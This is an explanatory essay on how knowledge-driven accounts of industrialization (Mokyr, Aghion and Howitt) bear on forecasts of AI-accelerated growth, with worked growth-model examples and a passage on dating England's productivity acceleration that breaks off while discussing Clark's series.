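# What knowledge-driven accounts of industrialization imply for AI-accelerated growth

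## The Industrial Enlightenment and the two forecasts drawn from it

The Industrial Enlightenment is the economic historian Joel Mokyr's name for an eighteenth-century European movement to collect knowledge of nature and the crafts, explain it, and pass it to people who could use it to make things. Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, credits the movement with turning the Industrial Revolution, a cluster of inventions that historians usually date from 1760 to 1830, into sustained growth. His account now figures in arguments about artificial intelligence, because if better knowledge once lifted economies out of near-stagnation, machines that do research might speed up growth again. Whether they would depends on what had been holding growth back, and historians disagree about that.

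### The growth record

Between 1300 and 1700, income per person in England and Sweden rose and fell with almost no upward trend, according to the Nobel Prize's popular essay *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). Important ideas still appeared in those centuries, including the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. Over the past 200 years, income per person has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year in the two countries and by almost 2 per cent in many industrial countries. Income doubles in about 47 years at 1.5 per cent and in 35 years at 2 per cent.

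Economies still grew a little during this near-stagnation. Mokyr (2004), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, cites older estimates by the economist Angus Maddison that put growth in western Europe at 0.13 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.15 per cent from 1500 to 1820, with Britain and the Netherlands nearer 0.28 per cent in the later period. Mokyr attributes most of this growth to trade and better institutions, and only a minor part to technology.

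British incomes cannot always have grown at the modern rate. Income per person was about $4,100 in 1890, in 1990 prices, and grew by 1.4 per cent a year afterwards. If it had grown at that rate for the previous three centuries too, the average person in 1590 would have lived on $61 a year, which is too little to survive on.

### Useful knowledge, access costs and tacit skill

Mokyr's explanation starts from *useful knowledge*, meaning knowledge of nature and technique that people can use to make or do things. He divides it into *propositional knowledge* of how the world works, such as science and mathematics, and *prescriptive knowledge* of how to do something, such as a recipe, design or procedure. People judge propositions by whether they are true and techniques by whether they work. Patent law follows the same distinction, so an inventor can patent an engine but an astronomer can't patent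 the discovery of Neptune.

Propositional knowledge in this sense is much broader than science. It includes tables of the strength of materials, the course of ocean currents and the observation that a certain fertiliser suits a certain soil, whether or not anyone can explain why.

Every technique rests on some knowledge of this kind, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. This base can be very narrow. When Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796, people knew almost nothing about it except that it worked. Mokyr (1999) points out in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that no vaccines against other diseases followed until the germ theory arrived decades later. A wider base lets inventors adapt a technique to new uses and steers them away from hopeless projects such as perpetual motion.

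Knowledge that one person keeps secret does little for an economy, so *access costs*, the costs to one person of acquiring what somebody else already knows, are important. *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (Mokyr 2005) divides these costs into four parts: finding out that someone has the knowledge, finding the cheapest source of it, acquiring it, and checking that it is sound. The relevant cost is the cost to the person who needs the knowledge or to an expert that person can consult. Most people would struggle to learn quantum mechanics, but a society with enough physicists can still use it.

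*Tacit skill* is ability that is learned by practice and hard to put into words. Even a recipe assumes that the cook can tell when water is boiling. Tacit skill is lost when the person who has it dies, unless an apprentice has learned it. In the eighteenth century it spread mostly through craftsmen who moved from town to town.

Mokyr (2005) defines the Industrial Enlightenment as "a belief in the possibility and desirability of economic progress and growth through knowledge". The belief came with a programme, which its supporters traced to the philosopher Francis Bacon. *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment* (Mokyr, 2024) describes two parts of this programme, which were directing research towards practical problems and making the results easy to find and use. The second part produced encyclopedias, technical dictionaries and a French series on the crafts of 80 volumes and more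 than 13,000 pages. It also produced clubs where manufacturers met natural philosophers, such as the Lunar Society in the English Midlands.

Engineers like John Smeaton were more typical of the movement than great theorists. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari 2026) describes how Smeaton built scale models of waterwheels and measured which design performed best, without much concern for why.

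### From the vacuum to the diesel engine

Mokyr's favourite illustration runs from seventeenth-century physics to the motor car. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli showed that the atmosphere has weight and presses on everything beneath it. Otto von Guericke then built a pump that could empty a vessel of air. Together these results suggested a machine in which steam fills a cylinder and is cooled until it turns to water, leaving a partial vacuum under the piston, so that the atmosphere pushes the piston down. Denis Papin made a model steam engine in 1707, and Thomas Newcomen had a working one by 1712.

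Physicists then tried to explain the engine. In 1824 Sadi Carnot described an ideal heat engine, and Rudolf Clausius and James Joule helped build the science of thermodynamics on such questions. One result was that any engine can turn at most 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Rudolf Diesel learned this theory as a student in Munich. He knew that steam engines wasted up to 90 per cent of the energy in their fuel and set out to design an engine that came closer to the theoretical limit. His engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel without a spark.

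Torricelli and Carnot added propositional knowledge, while Newcomen and Diesel added techniques. By Diesel's time, knowledge had become so much easier to access that a student could hear in a lecture hall what had taken physicists decades to work out. Building the engine also took tacit skill. Diesel had a patent in 1892 and published his theory in January 1893, but by that summer he had found a mistake in it. He needed until 1897, and the help of an Augsburg engineering works, to get a successful engine running.

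Historians dispute how strong the first link in this chain was. Nuvolari reports that most of them long thought science had contributed little to the early steam engine and that the engine had instead influenced physics. Mokyr concedes much of this. In Aventine's interview *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025), he says that science gained more from the steam engine than it contributed to it, though he still considers the discovery of air pressure and the vacuum necessary to the engine.

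About 70 years passed between Torricelli's discovery and Newcomen's engine, another 112 before Carnot's theory, and 73 more before Diesel's engine ran. Anyone who expects AI to speed up research will point to the 112 years when Newcomen's engine was in daily use but nobody had explained it. More thinking could plausibly have shortened that gap. It would probably have done less to shorten Diesel's four years in the Augsburg workshop, because he had to build engines and run them.

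### The economists' terms and the forecasters' terms

Economists usually track technique through *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and land. They cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth by subtracting the growth of inputs from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, while labour grows by 1 per cent, capital by 2 per cent and land not at all. Suppose also that labour earns 60 per cent of income, capital 30 per cent and land 10 per cent. Weighted by those shares, inputs grow by 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2 per cent. The remaining 1.8 percentage points of output growth are TFP growth.

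Better technique is the usual explanation for such a remainder, but the remainder also includes the effects of better management and every error in the data. Mokyr suspects a large error in recent decades. He told Aventine that national accounts suit an economy of wheat and steel and miss much of what people gain from free services such as satellite navigation.

A *general-purpose technology* is one with uses across most of the economy, such as steam power or electricity. Some technologies are general-purpose within research itself. In the text of his Nobel lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), Mokyr gives the example of the laser, which scientists have used to detect gravitational waves, map terrain and analyse rocks on Mars. AI could spread through offices and factories as electric motors did, or it could matter mainly as a tool for making discoveries.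 The forecasts below emphasize different roles.

In AI forecasting, a *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people at most intellectual work to far surpassing them. Forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or decades. Some measure it by economic growth instead, and call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Explosive growth* means growth in world output above 30 per cent a year, compared with around 3 per cent now. At 30 per cent, output doubles in a little over two and a half years and grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade. A takeoff in abilities need not bring explosive growth, and most of the disagreement between economists and AI forecasters is about whether it would.

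### The fast forecast and the slow forecast

The fast forecast is based on a literal reading of Mokyr's theory. Before 1750, he writes, Europeans had "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy", and inventions repeatedly stalled because nobody knew enough to develop them further. Then knowledge began to accumulate and circulate faster, explanations and techniques helped improve each other, and growth followed. In his 2005 paper, Mokyr calls the effective use of knowledge the primary cause of the West's rapid growth, if not the only one.

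AI that does research would add to both kinds of knowledge. AI that answers questions would cut at least the first three parts of access costs, though it might not make the answers easier to check. The Nobel Prize essay makes a mild forecast on this basis, that AI could strengthen the feedback between explanation and technique and make useful knowledge accumulate faster. The strong forecast adds that, if the supply of knowledge set the pace of growth, a large increase in supply should soon bring a large increase in growth.

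The theory does not predict how large the acceleration would be. Mokyr contrasts an economy growing at 0.2 per cent a year with one growing at 1.5 per cent, which is seven and a half times as fast. Multiplying today's growth in world output by the same factor gives about 22 per cent a year. This calculation is crude because it mixes growth per person with total growth, but it suggests that explosive growth would take something bigger than a repeat of the Industrial Revolution, which itself took generations.

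The slow forecast starts from the fact that industry took hold in Britain first, even though useful knowledge circulated fairly freely across western Europe and the Enlightenment was at least as French as it was British. Mokyr attributes this mainly to tacit skill, in which British craftsmen had a lead that nobody could match for a time. France had the better books, and he sums up the difference as "The English engineered and produced; the French wrote about it". Nuvolari observes that Mokyr's recent work, much of it with Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, gives increasing weight to mechanical skill, though Mokyr still thinks of the mechanics as steeped in a scientific way of thinking.

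Slow adoption could also delay progress even when both knowledge and skill were available. The French chemist Nicolas Leblanc found a way to make soda, an important industrial chemical, from salt. Britain had the workers to use the process but hardly used it until the 1820s. Mokyr gives the usual explanation, a heavy tax on salt. After the government repealed the tax, British production rose, and by the 1850s it was three times that of France. Attitudes could be a more lasting obstacle. Song China understood clockwork very well but, according to Mokyr, used it only for ornament. "Knowledge opens doors, but it does not force society to walk through them", he writes. On this reading, AI could produce many discoveries while output grew slowly, only as fast as firms reorganise, workers retrain and governments change their rules.

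Mokyr's work therefore provides material for both forecasts without contradicting itself. He treats explanations and techniques as complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Growth in each can therefore encourage growth in the other, which is the hope behind the fast forecast. But complements can also hold each other back, because if one grows while the other stays fixed, each addition is worth less than the one before. If skill and adoption also complement knowledge, the choice between the forecasts depends on which of these is scarce now.

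The two forecasts also rest on different comparisons. The first is between eighteenth-century Europe and earlier centuries, and it suggests that knowledge was decisive, since skilled craftsmen had long existed without producing sustained growth. The second is between Britain and France, where the decisive factor seems to have been skill. The first comparison seems closer to the case of AI, which adds over time to the knowledge available to every country. But an economy with abundant AI research and too few people or machines to put it into practice would be much like France in 1780.

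To choose between the forecasts, a reader has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What does the theory say keeps growth going, and what do its authors themselves expect from AI?
2. When did English productivity begin to grow, and how far did it trail the growth of knowledge? A long delay counts against the fast forecast.
3. Could coal, high wages or land explain industrialization with little help from knowledge?
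4. Which scarce input does AI supply: explanations, techniques or skills?
5. How many years did steam, electricity and computers take to raise output, and is AI spreading faster?
6. How much does technology improve when research effort rises by 1 per cent?
7. Why did earlier bursts of invention stall, and could the same thing happen again?
8. Will the firms and governments that own the best AI share what it discovers?
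9. Have economists and AI forecasters used the Industrial Revolution soundly as a precedent?
10. What range of growth rates do the answers imply when put together?

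## Stating the theory: Mokyr, Aghion and Howitt, and what they conclude about AI

In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) asked whether economic growth can last. In the published text, which Conversable Economist quotes at length, he distinguishes four sources of growth. The first is capital accumulation. The second is more trade and specialisation, which he calls Smithian growth, after Adam Smith. The third is better institutions, such as stronger property protection, which help land, labour and capital go where they produce most. He calls this Northian growth, after the economic historian Douglass North. The fourth is better technology, or Schumpeterian growth, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

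Capital, trade and institutions all have diminishing returns, which Mokyr calls the "curse of concavity". If capital earns 30 per cent of income, a standard production function implies that doubling the stock of machines and buildings raises output by only about 23 per cent, and the next doubling costs twice as much for the same percentage gain. Further cuts in trading costs yield less as those costs approach zero, because little remains to save. A country whose courts already enforce contracts fairly can't gain much from further court reform.

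Mokyr argues that technology may be different because science and technique help each other advance. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister built a microscope lens that removed the colour distortions and blur of earlier ones. Biologists could then see bacteria clearly, which helped lead to the germ theory of disease. That theory in turn helped scientists develop new vaccines, which nobody after Jenner had known how to do. X-ray crystallography, which shows how atoms are arranged, has contributed to more than 20 Nobel prizes and to the discovery of the structure of DNA.

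Feedback does not guarantee endless growth, though. Suppose each advance allows another four-fifths as large, so that a 10 per cent advance in science allows an 8 per cent advance in technique, which allows a 6.4 per cent advance in science. The scientific advances (10, 6.4, 4.1 and so on) add up to about 28 per cent before they die out. If each advance allowed another just as large, they would never die out. Mokyr says only that the loop "possibly diverges". He supports this with historical cases and does not estimate the strength of the feedback.

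Some of the evidence in his own lecture points the other way. Robert Gordon, an economist who expects slow growth, thinks inventors have already made most of the easy inventions, and drug companies now get far fewer new medicines per dollar of research than they did in 1950. Mokyr replies that science gives inventors better tools, and that the best inventions may be among the hardest to reach. That may be true, but someone has to pay for those tools, and each invention could cost more as a result.

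### The conditions Mokyr attaches

Mokyr thinks the loop depends on social conditions, and he names four that a society needs to generate new useful knowledge. It must reward its most talented people and not punish them for contradicting received opinion. It needs a competitive market for ideas, in which no single body has too much power over what people believe or study. Creative people must be free to move wherever they can do their best work. And government should be neither too controlling nor too absent.

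In his account, Europe came steadily closer to these conditions between 1450 and 1750, partly because it was divided into many rival states. He thinks the rewards for discovery are far larger today, since universities offer tenure, prizes bring fame, and a few inventors become rich. He worries more about the other conditions, and names hostility to immigrants, populist contempt for experts, misinformation and trade wars as threats. But he does not expect one country's mistakes to stop progress. He told Aventine that American cuts to science budgets would push research towards China and Europe, and might slow overall progress a little during the move.

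These are conditions for human researchers, and AI changes them unevenly. An AI system can do research without tenure or a visa, so talent and free movement might matter less. The market for ideas could become less competitive if a handful of firms own the best AI researchers. Mokyr's co-laureates, Aghion and Howitt, discuss this danger in much more detail because it follows directly from their model.

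### The Aghion–Howitt model

The Nobel committee gave Mokyr half of the 2025 prize for identifying the prerequisites of sustained growth (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth*, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a theory of growth through *creative destruction*, in which new products or methods displace old ones. They published the theory in 1992 as a mathematical model of firms competing to have the best technology.

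Aghion, in *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, his own Nobel lecture, reduced the model to a few steps:

1. Firms make final output Y from an intermediate good, such as an engine. If y is the quantity of that good and A its quality, then Y = A·y^α, with α between 0 and 1.
2. Each innovation multiplies quality by a factor γ (gamma), which is greater than 1. If γ is 1.1, each new engine is 10 per cent better than the one it replaces.
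3. Innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of λz a year. Here z is the amount of research and λ (lambda) is how productive each unit of research is.
4. Each innovation adds ln γ to the logarithm of quality, so average growth is g = λz ln γ.

Suppose 4 per cent of the workforce does research, and each percentage point produces one innovation every 20 years. Then z is 4, λ is 0.05, and an innovation arrives every five years on average. With γ at 1.1, ln γ is 0.095, and growth is 0.05 × 4 × 0.095 = 0.019, or 1.9 per cent a year, which is close to the long-run growth rate of industrial countries.

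AI could raise any of the three terms, by making researchers more productive, adding artificial researchers or finding bigger improvements. If it doubled λ and nothing else changed, growth would double to 3.8 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent a year would need about 2.8 innovations a year, nearly fourteen times as many as before, and every leading product would become obsolete after little more than four months. With enough AI, laboratories might innovate that quickly, but factories seem unlikely to replace their engines three times a year unless AI also transformed how engines are built and installed.

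The model also assumes that the same amount of research always yields the same percentage improvement, however advanced the technology already is, which Mokyr tries to explain. His loop is one reason this could be true, since better instruments and theories might offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Whether they do is a question about the *idea production function*, an equation relating new ideas to research effort and the ideas already found.

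### Why monopoly profit both drives and blocks innovation

Firms in the model do research because the winner gets a patent and can charge more than its costs until a better product comes along. If the leader earns a profit of π a year, investors discount future income at rate r, and rivals displace leaders at rate λz, the lead is worth π/(r + λz). With r at 5 per cent and λz at 0.2, as above, it is worth π/(0.05 + 0.2), or four years' profit.

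Faster innovation makes each innovation worth less to the firm that makes it. If AI doubles λ while profits and research effort stay the same, a unit of research produces twice as many innovations, but a lead is worth only 2.2 years' profit, so the research earns only about 11 per cent more. At the pace needed for 30 per cent growth, a lead is worth about four months' profit, so firms would invest only if AI had made innovations very cheap or very profitable.

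Profit is also a poor guide to how much research society needs. As the Nobel Prize essay explains, an old invention keeps its value for society after a rival has overtaken it, because later inventors build on it. Its owner ignores that value, so firms may do too little research. But a slightly better product can also take all of a competitor's profit, which economists call "business stealing", and the hope of doing so may lead firms to spend too much on research. Either effect can be larger in the model, and which one is larger varies between markets.

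Aghion regards another conflict as central to the theory. The prospect of monopoly profit motivates an innovator, who can then use that profit to keep the next innovator out, for instance by buying rivals or lobbying for rules that only large firms can meet. Schumpeter concluded that governments should leave monopolies alone to preserve the incentive. In Brown University's *Q&A with Peter Howitt* (2025), Howitt says that later versions of the model led him and Aghion to the opposite view for many markets. When new firms can enter easily, established ones have to keep innovating to stay ahead, and he reports that this "escape competition" effect often outweighs the loss of expected profit. The result does not apply everywhere, because competition can discourage firms that are far behind.

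### What the theory leaves unexplained

Conversable Economist (2025) calls the three winners fully deserving but thinks the committee overstated their achievement by crediting them with explaining innovation-driven growth. The winners have not established how much growth depends on education, savings, infrastructure or property rights, or whether governments should do research themselves or subsidise others to do it. Economists also cannot tell a rich country which policies would raise its growth by even half a percentage point a year. A forecast that AI will raise growth by about that much is therefore a forecast of a gain that economists do not know how to achieve by other means.

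Invezz's *Why the 2025 Nobel prize in economics is a warning* (2025) reports a separate complaint about Mokyr's half of the prize, that his cultural explanations are hard to test. The complaint has some force because his four conditions improved together, in the same part of the world and over the same three centuries, so the European record alone can't show which mattered most. The Aghion–Howitt model is easier to test, but it takes λ and γ as inputs. Researchers can use it to convert a faster rate of invention into a growth rate, but they first have to find out how much AI speeds up invention.

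### What the laureates expect from AI

Mokyr is enthusiastic about AI as a tool for science. In his lecture he called it "clearly a fabulous RA" (research assistant) and showed a paragraph, written by ChatGPT in under 20 seconds, praising AI research assistants. His examples included GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that has identified 2.2 million new crystal structures.

He was much more guarded about the economy when he spoke to Aventine three weeks after the prize announcement. He said that predicting AI's effects now would be like asking Newcomen how the steam engine would change the world. Asked about radical abundance, he replied, "It's not going to create abundance", but he was describing the net result. He expects climate change, public debt and ageing populations to drag living standards down, and would be content if AI kept them where they are. AI would have to contribute a good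 deal to offset all that, so his answer doesn't imply a small effect on productivity. He also expects a shortage of workers, not of jobs. In July 2026 he predicted that rejuvenation technologies would eventually do more for the economy than AI, according to *Нобелевский лауреат Мокир* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета.

His main fear is about institutions. He said in the lecture that they usually adapted to new technology in the past, but slowly. He compared them to species, which can adapt to gradual change but may die out after a sudden shock. On this view, faster progress in AI could make the problem worse, because governments and courts would have less time to adjust. He still held that view a year later, when the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Capitalisn't* presented him as less worried about AI than about the political and social institutions around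 it.

Howitt thinks AI will resemble steam, electricity and computers. He told Brown University that for a long time such technologies can seem to do most people nothing but harm, and that the benefits often come in unexpected ways. In a discussion at the Stockholm School of Economics in December 2025, he said that nobody knows in detail what will happen and that markets alone will not manage the transition.

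Howitt's case for regulation is partly about growth. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Peter Howitt on the transformative power of AI* (2025), he argues that a democracy will struggle to take full advantage of a technology unless a majority supports it, because those who lose from it will find political ways to block it. He also fears that AI will widen inequality. A very good speechwriter might use AI to write ten times as fast and earn a fortune, while others gain little.

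Aghion is the only one of the three to have estimated the size of AI's effect on productivity growth. According to Caixin Global's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI's Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026), he told a conference in Shanghai in September 2026 that automating the production of goods and services could add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, and that AI's help in producing ideas could add at least another 0.4. Together, these gains would leave productivity about 11 per cent higher after a decade than it would otherwise be. Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026) reports that he had told an audience in Barcelona in June that about 0.3 points a year would continue beyond the first decade.

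Aghion also warns about competition. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) point out that American productivity surged with information technology and then slowed after the early 2000s. One explanation is that the successful firms grew large enough to deter new ones, though they also mention mismeasurement and the possibility that digital inventions mostly improved entertainment. They add that the giants of the previous boom have dominated AI from the outset, especially in data and computing power.

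### Two answers from one formula

The figure of 0.68 comes from a formula that Aghion and Bunel took over from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* reached an answer about a tenth as large. The formula follows from Hulten's theorem, which states that a small cost saving in one activity raises economy-wide TFP by the saving multiplied by the activity's share of output. To get the gain over ten years, both papers multiply four numbers:

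| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks in which using AI is profitable | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added in exposed tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.70% | 6.84% | 9.7 |

Dividing by ten gives 0.07 percentage points a year for Acemoglu and 0.68 for Aghion and Bunel. No single assumption explains the whole gap, but exposure to AI accounts for about half of it in proportional terms. Combining Acemoglu's figure for exposure with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs would give 0.23 points a year.

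Acemoglu's figure for exposure comes from a study that assessed, task by task, whether a language model could save a worker significant time. The 60 per cent figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It is a share of tasks rather than of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar, which makes it the least reliable number in their calculation.

Aghion and Bunel make a stronger case about profitability. The 23 per cent figure is for computer vision, the automated analysis of images, at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will not become cheaper to use. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year, which raises the share to about half. If costs fell by 50 per cent a year, the share would reach 80 per cent.

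Acemoglu's estimate of cost savings differs from Aghion and Bunel's because they average different experiments. Acemoglu uses a 40 per cent gain for professionals writing with ChatGPT and a 14 per cent gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel add a 56 per cent gain for programmers and use the 25 per cent gain that the customer service staff reached later. Acemoglu suspects that experiments like these overstate AI's benefits because researchers tested it on easy tasks. When he allowed for harder ones, his estimate for the whole decade fell from 0.66 to 0.53 per cent, according to Klement on Investing's *AI gets the ice bucket challenge*. However, all three experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and much more capable systems have since replaced the tools they tested.

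Other estimates are closer to Aghion's. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year, building up from 65 American industries. The AI company Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from records of what people do with its Claude models, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). Aghion and Bunel also made a second estimate by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 per cent a year in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s, and from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent in the United States with information technology after 1995. These increases give a range of 0.8 to 1.3 points.

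The task formula cannot yield explosive growth, whatever its inputs. If AI removed all labour costs from every task, the first three inputs would all be 1, and TFP would rise by 57 per cent over ten years, or less than 5 per cent a year. That figure is rough because the formula is accurate only for small savings, but growth is limited in any case because the formula measures a one-off fall in the cost of existing tasks. Aghion and Bunel expect this kind of gain to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. The formula also leaves out *weak links*, necessary tasks whose slow improvement limits total output, which could make the gain smaller.

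A lasting acceleration would have to come mainly from AI that produces ideas, as Mokyr's theory also implies. In 2024 Aghion and Bunel thought this effect too uncertain to quantify. They noted that a list of several million candidate materials is of little use until someone tests them in a laboratory. Aghion's later figure of at least 0.4 points is modest by the standard of his own model. In the worked example above, it would require only about a fifth more innovations a year, while explosive growth would require nearly fourteen times as many.

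Official statistics may already contain some of this effect. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) treat AI as both a general-purpose technology and an improvement in the method of innovation. They find that American labour productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster in 2017–2024 than in 2012–2017, and that software products and software research contributed half of the increase, or 0.6 points a year. That figure covers all software, including much that has nothing to do with AI, so it is closer to an upper limit on AI's contribution through software than to an estimate of it.

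## Dating the acceleration: how long growth lagged behind knowledge

Measuring how long growth lagged behind knowledge requires a starting date for each, and both dates are open to argument. The rise in knowledge could be dated from any of several events. Movable-type printing spread across Europe after 1450. Francis Bacon published his programme for a practical science in 1620, and in 1660 a group of natural philosophers in London founded the Royal Society partly to carry it out. Newcomen had a working steam engine by 1712, and in 1769 James Watt patented one that used much less fuel. The start of economic growth is even harder to date, because nobody measured national income at the time and historians have had to reconstruct it from records of wages, prices, population and production.

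### A slower Industrial Revolution

Growth once seemed to have followed closely behind the great inventions. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, in *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* (1962), found that it had sped up in the 1740s and again in the last two decades of the eighteenth century. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut these estimates heavily. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, compares the old and new figures for growth in British income per person:

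| Period | Deane and Cole (% a year) | Crafts (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Average income rose by 17 per cent between 1800 and 1830 at Crafts's estimated growth rate, compared with 61 per cent at Deane and Cole's. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, explains that Deane and Cole had used an inappropriate price index to convert money incomes into real ones. Estimates of total factor productivity (TFP) growth for those three decades have fallen even further, from 1.3 per cent a year to 0.19 per cent. TFP growth then rose to 0.46 per cent a year between 1830 and 1856, and to 1.34 per cent between 1856 and 1873, roughly a century after Watt's patent.

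Some economic historians dispute Crafts and Harley's lower estimates of growth. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices fell faster after 1770 than Crafts and Harley had allowed, so cotton output must have grown faster. Total output was 75 per cent higher in 1801 than in 1760 on Cuenca's figures, and 49 per cent higher on Crafts's. The population grew by about 40 per cent over the same years, so income per person rose by about 25 per cent on Cuenca's figures and 6 per cent on Crafts's. Crafts and Harley replied that Cuenca's figures would make cotton implausibly important in 1770. Peter Temin objected that Britain exported glass, soap, buttons and many other goods, which suggests that technical progress reached well beyond cotton and iron. Even so, Mokyr reports a consensus that growth in the whole economy did not increase suddenly.

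The longest output series also supports a gradual acceleration. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) added up production in farming, industry and services, and found that income per person doubled between 1270 and 1700. An earlier paper from the same team, *English Economic Growth*, puts average growth over those centuries at 0.20 per cent a year, with the fastest growth during the Black Death crisis and after 1650. For 1700 to 1870, Broadberry and colleagues (2010) found growth of 0.48 per cent a year.

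Income per person is an unreliable way to date the effects of knowledge, because it can rise when knowledge doesn't. It grew quickly during the Black Death because the survivors had more land each. To find out when people became better at producing things, a historian has to remove the effect of changes in population.

### Backing productivity out of wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, do this for England from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model assumes that people produce output Y from a fixed amount of land Z and a number of workers L, with productivity A:

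Y = A · Z^α · L^(1−α)

Employers hire workers until the last one adds just enough output to cover the wage. Taking logarithms then gives a labour demand equation:

w = constant + a − αl

Here w is the log of the real wage, a the log of productivity and l the log of the number of workers. The slope α measures how sharply wages fall as more people work the same land. Long series exist for wages and population, so historians can solve for a once they know α.

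Because population and wages affect each other, Bouscasse and colleagues use the Black Death of 1348, which cut the number of workers for reasons that had nothing to do with the economy. They compare average wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. Dividing the rise in log wages by the fall in log population gives an α of 0.70. With that slope, the 32 per cent fall in population that they estimate the plague caused raises wages by about 31 per cent.

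Suppose that the population later doubles and wages fall by 20 per cent. The calculation has three steps:

1. The log of the population rises by ln 2 = 0.693, which on its own would lower log wages by 0.70 × 0.693 = 0.485, a fall of 38 per cent.
2. Log wages actually fall by only 0.223, because ln 0.8 = −0.223.
3. Productivity must account for the difference, so a rises by 0.485 − 0.223 = 0.262, or about 30 per cent.

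Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. These figures suggest that productivity made no lasting gain in more than three centuries. After 1630, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict.

The fuller versions of the model add capital, recurrent plagues and the response of population to income. The last of them also lets land become less important after 1760. All three agree about the period before 1600, but they disagree widely about the Industrial Revolution:

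| Model | Before 1600 (% a decade) | From 1600 to about 1800 (% a decade) | After 1810 (% a decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital and population response | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Also with land's importance falling | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, in which growth is 2 per cent a decade at first and 5 per cent later. The first rate is about 0.2 per cent a year, too slow for anyone alive at the time to notice, and the second is about 0.5 per cent a year. The statistical range for the later period is 3 to 8 per cent a decade. If English people also worked more days a year, as some evidence suggests, the two rates rise to 3 and 6 per cent a decade, but growth still begins around 1600.

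Growth most likely began in 1600 according to both the simple model and the fuller versions, but the date is uncertain. The simple model gives a 59 per cent probability that growth began before the Civil War of the 1640s and a 73 per cent probability that it began before 1680.

Productivity in the model includes the effects of better institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation as well as knowledge, and it would also rise if employers gradually lost their power to hold wages down. So the model can date the start of productivity growth without showing that knowledge caused it.

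### How much of the acceleration came from land

In the preferred version, 1 per cent more land would have raised output by 0.54 per cent before industrialization, but by only 0.29 per cent by 1860. This elasticity fell mainly because coal-burning steam engines replaced horses, firewood and human muscle, all of which needed land.

The change in the elasticity makes a large difference because the English population was growing by about 10 per cent a decade. With the elasticity at 0.54, productivity would have had to grow by more than 5 per cent a decade just to keep wages steady, compared with about 3 per cent at 0.29. Explaining why wages rose after 1800 therefore takes much more productivity growth in a model that ignores the change than in one that allows for it.

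The last two rows of the table give a rough measure of land's contribution. Productivity growth rises by 13 percentage points, from 3 to 16 percent a decade, if land's importance is held constant, but by only 3 points if land's importance is allowed to fall. Land's declining importance therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the acceleration that appears as productivity growth in the model that holds it constant.

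That does not reduce the contribution of knowledge by three-quarters, because the steam engine itself had to be invented. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail in the model determines whether the change is called a rise in productivity or a change in the structure of the economy. In an essay on an earlier draft, Steinsson gave growth rates of 3 per cent a decade from 1600 and 4 per cent after 1760, and called the acceleration minimal. The size of the acceleration is evidently more sensitive to modelling choices than its date is.

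### Clark's conflicting series

An earlier productivity series for England, by the economic historian Gregory Clark, shows the country no more productive in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find a rise of 95 per cent between 1500 and 1850. Clark inferred productivity from wages, rents and returns on capital. All output ends up as somebody's income, so if these payments all rise after allowing for inflation, the economy must be getting more from its inputs. He averaged the changes in the payments, weighting each by its share of income.

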